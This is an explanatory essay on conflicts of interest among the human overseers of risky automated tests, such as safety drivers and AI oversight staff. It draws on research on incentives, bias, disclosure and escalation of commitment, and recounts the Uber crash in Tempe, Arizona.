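# Conflicts of interest in human oversight: when the person who can stop a risky test wants it to proceed

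## What does it mean for an overseer to have a stake in the test?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Carmakers rely on it when they test driverless cars on public roads, as do AI companies when they test models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The person who can step in may also have reasons to let the system run. For example, a test driver in an automated car sees a warning light come on because a forward sensor has stopped working. Her instructions are to take over and end the run, but she waits to see whether the light goes out. The same light came on twice last week and went out by itself, her team needs one more completed run before a demonstration on Friday, and her contract comes up for renewal next month.

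The driver is awake, has working brakes and knows what the light means, but she has a conflict of interest. The US National Academies, in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, define this as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. They had doctors and medical researchers in mind, but the definition also fits the driver. Her primary interest is the safety of everyone on the road, and her secondary interests are the demonstration and the contract.

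### The basic terms

The driver is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve a system's actions or can interrupt them, though usage of the term varies. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reserves "in the loop" for people who take part in every decision and uses "on the loop" for people who monitor the system's overall operation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase more broadly for anyone who takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm, and they deliberately do not require that the person do any good. Someone who approves every output unread is still a human in the loop, so the label is little evidence of safety.

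An *overseer*'s job is to watch a system and reduce its risks, with some power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to deliberately give someone this role, train that person and fit the role into its structure.

The *fallback operator* is the overseer who has to take over or halt the system when it fails. The term comes from vehicle testing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, set out how companies should choose and train such people in its *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection, training* (2019), which applies to cars that should not need a fallback operator once they are finished. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes a similar role in cars with less automation, that of a qualified user who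 responds both to the car's requests for help and to evident failures. A fallback operator must also be ready to act without such a request.

The *sponsor* is the person or organisation that wants the test done and gains if it succeeds. Here that is the car company, which also employs the driver. *Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt a test and keep it halted. The driver can brake, but she lacks stop authority if a supervisor can tell her to restart ten minutes later with the same faulty sensor. A *stake* is anything an overseer gains if the test continues or loses if it stops.

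### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that a person must meet to serve it. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four.

The first is *causal power*. The overseer must be able to make a difference to the system or its effects, for example through a stop button or the right to override an output. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. But a factory worker with a working stop button might see a robot arm begin to swing slightly wide of its marked zone and not press the button, because a halt would scrap the batch and the worker's bonus depends on finished batches.

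*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. An engineer who designed a pressure vessel will usually know more about these things than anyone else in the room. She might see the gauge pass the agreed limit, understand exactly what this implies, and still let the pressure climb because nobody has ever recorded how the vessel behaves above that limit.

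The third condition, *self-control*, requires that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Sleep deprivation and alcohol take this ability away, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if, for example, watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. But a controller would still meet the condition if he were rested and calm, saw an alarm during a trial of software he had spent six years building, and decided after some thought that the software deserved the chance to recover on its own.

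All three of these people have the power, the knowledge and the self-control. They lack *fitting intentions*, the fourth condition, which requires the overseer to intend to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues illustrate failure with an extreme case, a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour. They mention more briefly an overseer who has "other conflicting interests", which is the ordinary case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, describes the condition as sustained motivation to do the job diligently. The word "sustained" seems right, because the test driver may well have started the day with fitting intentions and lost them later.

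Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that the worker, the engineer and the controller are each fully answerable for what happens next, and are useless as safeguards all the same. Making someone responsible for safety does not give that person the right aims. (The account allows for shared responsibility, so an employer who could have changed the bonus scheme may be answerable too.)

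Sterz and colleagues list role conflict, discussed below, as a threat only to fitting intentions, but it could also threaten epistemic access. The National Academies point out that a secondary interest can influence people who are not conscious of it. An overseer might sincerely intend to reduce risk and still look a little less hard for bad news. Her stake would then have damaged her epistemic access while leaving her intentions, as far as she can tell, intact. Sterz and colleagues say that much of their mapping from causes to conditions still needs empirical research.

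### When one person has two jobs

One example of role conflict comes from hiring. A company uses an AI system to rank applicants, and one employee must both guard against unfairness in the rankings and, as HR manager, invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite some additional people who look less suitable on paper, the employee can't correct it without doing the HR manager's job badly.

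A person can hold two roles without a conflict of interest. Gaube and colleagues distinguish roles from the people who hold them, and describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also overrides it when it errs. Both roles call for a correct diagnosis, so they rarely conflict. The HR manager's roles conflict whenever fairness means giving up a place on the interview list.

The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest, where one of two duties should clearly come first, from a conflict of obligation, where neither clearly does. A fallback operator has a conflict of interest, because her employer put her in the seat to keep people safe, and finishing the run is supposed to come second. The HR manager is harder to classify. She arguably faces two legitimate duties and no temptation, and her employer may never have told her which duty comes first. Crootof and colleagues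 recommend that rule-makers state what a human in the loop is there to do, partly because some of the possible roles conflict.

### Kinds of stake

The most obvious stake is money, such as a bonus for completed runs or shares whose value depends on the result. Career often matters more, since an overseer who stops a test that turns out to have been fine can lose a promotion, a contract or a reputation for good judgment. The schedule becomes a stake when other people have made plans around the test date and a halt would let them down. Scientific curiosity is also a stake, because stopping the test prevents the observation the overseer hoped to make. Belief in the project is another, because it makes it easy for an overseer to dismiss any alarm as false. Finally, almost anyone who has begun a task wants to finish it. Disclosure forms don't cover this stake, which is the smallest and probably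 the most common.

Rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money. The National Academies think this is reasonable because money is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts more. But a company could forbid its test drivers to own shares, and enforce the ban perfectly, without changing any of their reasons to wait before stopping a test.

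Some stakes come from the consequences of stopping a test. Gaube and colleagues include the economic and reputational harm from an intervention among the factors that decide whether it is feasible. Smaller burdens can also create a stake, including reporting requirements that are presumably meant to make overseers more careful. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they will have no good explanation to put in the report.

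### The employer's stake

An overseer with no personal stake in a test, such as shares, a bonus or curiosity about the result, can still act on her employer's stake. The employer can influence her through orders ("finish the run, then report it"), targets and staffing, as when a manager puts one person on a job that needs two or gives the next shift to someone who stops tests less often.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that operators will have appropriate intentions as one of the flawed assumptions behind human oversight. It argues that personal values and pressures related to time, cost and profit shape those intentions. Crootof and colleagues think that putting a person in the loop is very unlikely to change the outcomes a company prefers if that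 person is steeped in the company's culture.

Some experimental evidence supports this. The EDPS reports work by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system that either corrected for bias or did not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even where those interests were only implicit. Lending is very different from road testing, and unfairness is easier to overlook than a collision. Still, the result suggests that an employer's interests can influence overseers without an explicit order.

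The remedy depends on whether the stake is the driver's own or the company's. The company can address a personal stake by changing the driver's bonus or finding another driver, but a replacement would inherit the company's stake.

### Problems that resemble a stake

An overseer with no stake in a dangerous test may still fail to stop it because she didn't notice the danger. Gaube and colleagues observe that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Remedies for this include shorter shifts, better alerts, and occasional false alarms to keep overseers attentive. Airport screening software, for instance, inserts fake threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether he caught them.

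Or she may have noticed and trusted the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. The EDPS cites an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Automation bias can explain this drop even if the radiologists had no stake in the result. Useful remedies include showing overseers real system failures during training and having them record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

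Or she may not have known what to do, in which case she needs training. The vehicle industry has put a lot of work into this. Most recently, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, sets out how examiners from SAE's scheme certify a test driver's skill. The driver in the opening scene could hold the highest certificate available and still wait for the light to go out.

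Laux separates overseers' lack of competence from their wrong incentives, and proposes different institutional remedies for each, such as rotating auditors so that they do not come to depend on one client. But he classes tiredness and boredom as incentive problems, alongside money. It seems better to keep them apart, since rest can cure tiredness but does not remove a financial interest. In practice the problems overlap. After months without an incident an overseer may stop checking, and Sterz and colleagues accept that this "learned carelessness" could be described as either a lapse of self-control or a drift in intentions. A rough way to tell the problems apart is to imagine the stake gone and everything else unchanged. If the overseer would then have stopped the test, more training would not have helped, and the remedy has to change who appoints her, who pays her and who can overrule her.

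### A matter of degree

Nearly everyone who works on a test wants something from it, so asking whether an overseer has a stake at all is of little use. The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway a decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at risk, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone will review the decision. By these measures, the driver's conflict is worse if she has worked for the company for years than if she came for the day, and milder if a rule fixed in advance leaves her nothing to decide when that light comes on.

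Saying that she has a conflict of interest doesn't accuse her of anything, because a conflict exists whether or not the person gives in to it. The National Academies describe it as "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". People who are told they have a conflict often reply that they would never let it affect them, or ask others to look at their decisions instead. But outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage. Judging the decision is especially difficult with a risky test. If the light had gone out and the run had ended well, the driver's record would show a completed run, and nobody would have learned whether she had been right to wait.

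Having a stake in a test doesn't necessarily mean a person should be excluded from overseeing it. The National Academies give the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. A medical centre may let that scientist help design an early trial because the product might not be safe without the scientist's involvement. Similarly, the person who best understands a new machine's warning light may often be the one who built the sensor and most wants it to work. Removing that person would reduce the conflict of interest, but the remaining overseer would know less about the machine.

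## How does a stake change the decision to stop?

The driver who sees the warning light has to weigh the chance of an accident against the trouble of ending the run. Suppose an accident would do society 1,000 units of harm, and stopping would do 10, through lost data, delay and the crew's wasted day. Suppose also that stopping is certain to prevent the accident. If p is the probability of an accident when the run continues, society should want her to stop whenever p × 1,000 is greater than 10, or p is above 1%.

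### The overseer's threshold

Suppose the driver weighs only her own losses. Most of the harm would fall on whoever the car hit, so she might bear 50 of the 1,000, through her own injuries, her guilt and perhaps the end of her career. But if she bears the whole loss from the delay, through the missed demonstration and the contract, she loses the full 10 by stopping. She therefore stops only when p × 50 is greater than 10, which means p must be above 20%.

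At any risk between 1% and 20%, the driver will let the car run when society would want it stopped. At a risk of 10%, for example, carrying on gives society an expected loss of 100 and saves it 10, while the driver has an expected loss of 5 and saves 10. Carrying on is the sensible choice for her given what she stands to gain and lose, so she may do it without being reckless or confused.

The overseer's threshold for stopping the test is her own loss from stopping divided by her own loss from the harm, so it depends on the ratio of the two losses and not on their size. If she bore 5% of the harm and 5% of the delay, she would lose 0.5 by stopping and 50 if the harm occurred, so she would stop at a 1% probability of harm, as society would want.

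An employer could therefore correct the driver's threshold by changing either her loss from an accident or her loss from stopping. With penalties, it would have to raise her loss from an accident from 50 to 1,000, and no driver has that much to lose. Alternatively, it could cut her loss from stopping from 10 to 0.5, perhaps by paying her in full for abandoned runs and deciding on her contract before the test. The second approach looks more practical, but an employer could overdo it. An overseer who loses 50 from an accident and only 0.1 from a delay will stop at any risk above 0.2%, and will end many runs that were worth finishing.

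There is some evidence that professionals respond to this sort of arithmetic. *Incentivizing calculated risk-taking* reports an experiment with working bank loan officers, who examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions when their pay depended strongly on how the loans turned out. The effect was weaker when the pay came late or when the officers' losses were capped, like those of the driver who bears 50 out of 1,000.

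### Misreading the alarm

So far the driver has known the risk, but in practice she has to infer it. Suppose the risk is 0.5% before the light comes on, and the light is ten times more likely to come on when the car is dangerous than when it is safe. When it comes on, she can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and multiply the odds of danger by ten. A risk of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, which become 10 to 199, a risk of about 4.8%.

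Now suppose she thinks the light is only twice as likely to come on when the test is dangerous as when it is safe. The odds of danger become 2 to 199, so she puts the risk at just under 1%. She would let the test continue even if she weighed the outcomes exactly as society does.

The driver may be justified in treating the light as less informative than the manual indicates, since it came on twice last week and went out by itself. This makes the error hard to catch, because a driver who wants the run to finish will give the same explanation as one who has sensibly learned from experience.

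The two failures compound. The table shows how many alarms each kind of overseer would need before stopping the test, assuming the alarms are independent and equally strong evidence.

| Overseer | Stops above | Risk inferred after one alarm | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's costs, correct reading | 1% | 4.8% | 1 |
| Own stake, correct reading | 20% | 4.8% | 2 |
| Society's costs, discounted reading | 1% | just under 1% | 2 |
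| Own stake, discounted reading | 20% | just under 1% | 6 |

By the sixth alarm, someone reading the evidence correctly would put the risk above 99.9%. Repeated alarms from one faulty sensor are not really separate evidence, so the exact count means little. But in this example, either failure alone delays the stop by one alarm, and the two together delay it by five.

A raised threshold and a biased reading also need different remedies. If the company pays the driver for abandoned runs, her threshold falls to 1%, but she still reads the light as a risk of just under 1% and drives on. If an engineer with no stake reads the light for her and reports a risk of 4.8%, she drives on because her threshold is still 20%. Changing what she gains and loses corrects the threshold, but correcting the reading requires having someone else do it or deciding beforehand how much each alarm will count. A *stopping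 rule* does the latter by setting, before the test, a condition under which it must be halted or reviewed. Clinical trials use statistical versions of such rules.

### Do people know that they are misreading?

A driver who knew what the light meant and only pretended to doubt it would have a threshold problem. Better pay would make her honest, but it would not help a driver who sincerely believed the light meant less than it did, so it matters which kind of driver is more common.

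Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate deliberate slanting from sincere bias. Participants valued a company, some on the side that wanted a high valuation and others on the side that wanted a low one. They gave public statements, where slanting the figure might benefit them, and private judgments, where they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgments leaned the same way as the public ones, and the researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

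This result bears more directly on oversight than any other in this literature. It suggests that paying an overseer to be accurate, after giving her a side, comes too late. The participants were valuing a company on paper, though, which leaves more room for opinion than assessing a sensor fault does.

Professionals seem to be open to the same influence. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after a run of American accounting scandals, proposes "moral seduction theory", which holds that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper offers a theory about auditors rather than an experiment on them, but there are some data on other professions. In research by George Loewenstein and colleagues, described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners showed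 motivated bias when they judged rules about conflicts of interest in their own fields.

The clarity of the evidence also matters. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to put money into marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback on how the product was doing and others received ambiguous feedback. Then everyone received bad news, and only those who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending. A light that sometimes goes out by itself is ambiguous feedback, so a company that repaired its false alarms would be addressing biased reading as well as annoyance.

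### Why disclosure can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy against conflicts of interest relies at least partly on disclosure. In the model, disclosure doesn't change the driver's threshold, because telling the safety manager about her contract doesn't change the contract. Disclosure might still help if it led the manager to trust her reading of the light less, but the manager would have to discount it by the right amount, and the driver would have to keep reporting as she did before.

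*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest made advice more biased. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates recommended about $20 on average when their pay was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people receiving the advice discounted it more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18.

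Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel free to give biased advice once they have honestly warned the listener. The same three researchers examine both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), along with how the listener's behaviour determines whether disclosure backfires.

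Other laboratories have found disclosure more useful. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement. Defenders of disclosure argue that people outside the laboratory face feedback, sanctions and professional norms that the coin-jar task lacks. Cain and Banker reply that the experiments with good results tend to make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. Cain ran some of the original experiments, so he has a stake in this argument. But the reply fits the findings on private judgment, because a driver who sincerely believes that the sensor is faulty will show a listener no signs of lying.

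Reputation might be a stronger check. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Competition is unlikely to discipline an overseer in the same way, because a safety manager usually can't choose between competing drivers watching the same light.

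### Escalation of commitment

An overseer who approved the test has an extra reason to let it continue, because stopping would suggest that she was wrong to approve it. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action *escalation of commitment*. In the model, this tendency could work through either channel. If admitting the mistake adds another 5 to the driver's loss from stopping, her threshold rises from 20% to 30%. If she avoids admitting the mistake to herself, she misreads the light.

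The idea goes back to an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students played an executive at a struggling company who had to give $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. They then read how both divisions had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between them. Half learned that the chosen division had done badly and the other had recovered, and half learned the reverse. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives the figures for the 119 students who had made the first decision themselves. Those who received bad news put 64.8% of the new money into their original choice, compared with 46.0% for those who received good news. The difference was smaller among students who took over from an earlier decision-maker.

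Staw's finding that bad news makes responsible people invest more has not proved very reliable. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which his effect was strongest, with 96 people, and found that they reinvested 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. Armstrong and his colleagues used Staw's own case materials, changed the subject from research to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's. Across all seven, students reinvested about 54% after bad news and 55% after good news.

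A closer replication also failed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), translated Staw's text into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the successful division. Whether they had made the first decision themselves made no detectable difference, and nor did the combination of responsibility and bad news. Staw had also asked the responsible participants to justify their first choice in writing, but the replication left this step out because it might improve memory for the material. If escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, that step may have contributed to Staw's result.

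Some later evidence is positive. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when the investment had been their own decision. Evidence is stronger for the related *sunk-cost effect*, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already put into it. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered them a ticket that was better in every respect. About 23% kept the one they had earned. The ordinary tendency to overvalue what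 one owns explained about a third of this.

Armstrong and his colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if Staw's result had been replicated every time. Staw's participants did not have enough information to work out which division deserved the money, so a case could be made for either. The experiment showed that people responsible for the earlier decision chose differently after bad news, not that they chose wrongly. Similarly, an engineer who continues a test after a first alarm because she knows the machine well may look, to an observer, like one who continues because she can't bear to admit a mistake.

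The best field study, *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. A loan officer's superiors have to decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay, and admitting it reflects on whoever approved the loan. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off, as one would expect if the departing managers had been reluctant to recognise their own mistakes. But new managers have a stake too. They can blame early losses on their predecessors and take credit for the recovery, so they may write off too much. The study therefore shows that changing the managers changes the decision, but it doesn't show that the new managers' decisions were right.

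A new overseer may also inherit the previous overseer's commitment. Białek and his colleagues mention research in which people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. They decided that this couldn't explain their own result, because their participants had favoured the successful division whoever chose it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt that directly tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and classes the outcome as mixed.

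Another proposed way to prevent escalation is to hold decision-makers accountable for how they decided rather than for how things turned out. This is attractive for overseers, because a driver who expects a fair review of her reasoning has less to fear from stopping a run that would have been fine. However, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication of the experiment behind this proposal. The replicators followed the original closely, found no effect, and then tried again with a stronger form of accountability. Fair reviews may still be worth having because they give overseers less to fear from stopping, but there is little basis for expecting them to prevent escalation.

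### When the sponsor decides how much evidence is enough

A sponsor can also influence a decision by choosing when to stop collecting evidence, even if nobody misreads or hides anything. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) worked out how in *Research and the Approval Process*.

The model has two players. An *informer* does research and wants approval for some activity, and an *evaluator* decides whether to grant it. The activity is either good or bad, and both players initially believe it is good with probability q. The informer gains from approval in either case. The evaluator gains from approving a good activity and loses from approving a bad one, and both players get nothing from a rejection. At every moment the informer can pay for a little more research. The results drift upward if the activity is good and downward if it is bad, with random noise, and both players see them. The informer can't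 fake or conceal a result, and controls only whether to continue.

For comparison, Henry and Ottaviani use a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the 1940s, in which one person pays for the research, makes the decision and bears all the consequences. The best policy is to continue the research while that person's belief lies between two standards, approve when it reaches the upper one and reject when it falls to the lower one.

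Once there are two people, the evaluator has a *myopic cutoff*, the belief at which she would be indifferent if she had to decide immediately. If she gains G by approving a good activity and loses B by approving a bad one, the cutoff is the probability q that the activity is good for which q × G = (1 − q) × B. With the driver's numbers, approving a safe run gains 10 by avoiding the delay, and approving a dangerous one loses 990, the harm of 1,000 less the same 10. The cutoff is then 99% confidence that the run is safe, which is the same as the earlier threshold of a 1% chance of danger.

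Suppose first that the informer can make only one request, which the evaluator must accept or reject. Henry and Ottaviani call this *informer authority*. The informer will stop researching as soon as the belief reaches 99%, because that is just enough to win approval. More research could raise the belief, which wouldn't benefit the informer, or lower it and put the approval at risk. The evaluator approves, but approval at that belief is worth nothing to her on average.

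Suppose research is free, nobody is in a hurry, and both players begin 90% confident that the system is safe. The informer will continue until that confidence reaches either 99% or zero. Average confidence across all cases must stay at 90%, so it reaches 99% in about 91% of them (0.90 divided by 0.99). Of the approved systems, 1% are dangerous, which is about 0.9% of all systems. Since 10% of all systems are dangerous, roughly one dangerous system in eleven gets through, even though every published result is accurate and the evaluator draws the correct conclusion from it. None would get through if the research continued until the truth was clear.

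The decision-maker does better if she can refuse to decide and wait for more evidence. The approval standard then rises above 99%, but an informer who faces this higher standard gives up sooner when early results are poor, so some good projects are abandoned for lack of research.

She does better still if she can commit to a standard before the research begins. In the basic model, she sets it lower than the standard she would otherwise insist on, though still above the myopic cutoff, because a reachable target keeps the informer working. Both players are at least as well off as they would be without the commitment. People usually defend rules fixed in advance as protection against giving way under pressure, but here the rule also protects the informer against growing demands.

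Henry and Ottaviani compare these arrangements to stages in American drug regulation. At first, companies could largely decide when to sell a drug. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask for more evidence. Amendments in 1962, passed after thalidomide caused birth defects, let the FDA set standards before the research started.

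In the model, informer authority can be better for society when research is expensive or delay is harmful. An evaluator who doesn't pay for the research asks for too much of it, and one who doesn't share the informer's gains sets too strict a standard. Letting the informer decide when the evidence is sufficient reduces both problems, but leads to more bad approvals than a stricter evaluator would allow.

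That is a serious argument against excessive caution, but it applies poorly to dangerous tests. Research in the basic model costs the informer money and hurts nobody. A road test gathers evidence by exposing people to the car, so continuing the research can itself cause harm. Henry and Ottaviani come close to this case in an extension, where a planner who counts the cost of research may commit to a stricter standard to discourage excessive testing of unpromising drugs. The social total also counts the informer's gain in full, which a pedestrian endangered by the test might not accept.

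Real evaluators may not behave like the one in the model either. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of a related game, in which a researcher could influence the result by choosing the sample. Participants playing the researcher behaved much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. It would be unwise to assume that readers of a sponsor's evidence will correct for how the sponsor collected it.

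### From the laboratory to physical danger

Hardly any of these experiments put anyone in even imaginary danger. The main exception is a role-play in Armstrong's 1970s paper *Social Irresponsibility in Management*. Groups acted as the managers of a company selling a dangerous drug called Panalba and decided what to do about it. None of the 57 groups in the standard version withdrew the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong asked people outside the exercise about that decision, 97% called it irresponsible.

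Those two verdicts differ enormously, and playing a role was enough to cause the difference, since nobody in the groups owned any shares. But the patients were also fictional, and people who know that may play a ruthless executive with some enthusiasm. They would perhaps have hesitated if real patients had been at risk.

The driver is in the car, so real danger changes her calculation in a way that no laboratory has reproduced. If a crash would probably injure her badly, her own loss might be 500 instead of 50, and her threshold for stopping would fall from 20% to 2%. Fear for their own safety wouldn't lower the threshold of an overseer who watches from an office, or of a driver whose car mainly threatens pedestrians, because the accident would hurt someone else.

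Staw's students could think for as long as they liked, while a driver may have two seconds. Self-justification probably takes longer than that, so escalation is more likely to affect the decision to send the car out again tomorrow than the decision to brake. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, but a driver or engineer works on a project for months and sees many alarms turn out to be harmless. The experiments might easily understate how a long attachment affects the way someone interprets a warning light.

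The software-marketing experiment suggests that expertise helps when it makes the evidence clearer, but it doesn't seem to make people immune to escalation. Białek and his colleagues cite research on doctors who continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with the same symptoms. In a 2026 experiment with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one.

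None of the percentages from these studies can be applied to a test track. The threshold argument doesn't depend on them, because it follows from who bears which losses. Biased reading has reasonable support, and the finding that people believe their own slanted judgments is a good reason not to rely on an overseer's sincerity. The evidence for escalation of commitment is much weaker than its reputation, and Staw's 64.8% is a poor basis for designing a safety arrangement. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign bonuses to the people who can stop a dangerous machine and then record the injuries. Something close to a direct test exists only for less dangerous work, such as pollution auditing, where a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat studied auditors' pay and appointment. For physical danger, most of the evidence has to come from accident investigations.

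## What happened when the people running a test also had to stop it?

Accident investigators have examined a few risky tests closely enough to establish who wanted the test, who could have stopped it and what those people knew at the time. Three of the four cases below ended in deaths: a self-driving car in Arizona, a submersible in the North Atlantic and a reactor in Soviet Ukraine. The fourth is a Tesla test programme that journalists have described from interviews, and none of the drivers they spoke to had crashed.

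### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A fallback operator sat in the driver's seat. After a twenty-month investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which gives an unusually full account of how Uber ran its tests.

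The operator's phone streamed a television programme for the whole trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB worked out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

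Nothing in the investigation suggests that the safety driver had a stake in finishing the run. Her one performance award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and she would presumably have watched television even if nobody had cared whether the car completed its loop. She failed to pay attention, which is a separate problem from a conflict of interest. The company had a stake in finishing the run, and that stake affected how much depended on her attention.

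Uber badly wanted the programme to succeed. It had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December, and many observers thought the company's future depended on the technology, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving division and was due to visit in April. The Arizona team hoped to take him on a ride without human interventions, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Uber's cars then needed an intervention about every 13 miles, compared with every 5,600 miles for Google's.

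The operator could brake at any moment, but it is much less clear who could have halted the programme. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It gave those duties to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the cars on the road and for judging whether they should be there. Arizona didn't make up for this, because it required no application or safety plan from companies testing with a person in the car. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

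In September and October 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until then, one had watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change allowed it to run more vehicles. Morris reports that some employees objected on safety grounds. The investigators accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that the remaining operator had more to do and had lost a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. She would probably not have streamed television for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job was to record problems.

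Every Uber car had a camera facing inwards, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage, although she had completed the same route 73 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors' checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Phone use at the wheel was grounds for dismissal under Uber's policy, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew that operators used their phones, and could have found out how often by watching the recordings.

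The car's design made the operator's attention even more important. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

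Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Uber had technical reasons for both decisions, but both left the operator to catch what the software missed. After the crash, Uber's engineers solved the interference problem by changing their radar's frequency, and they left Volvo's system running.

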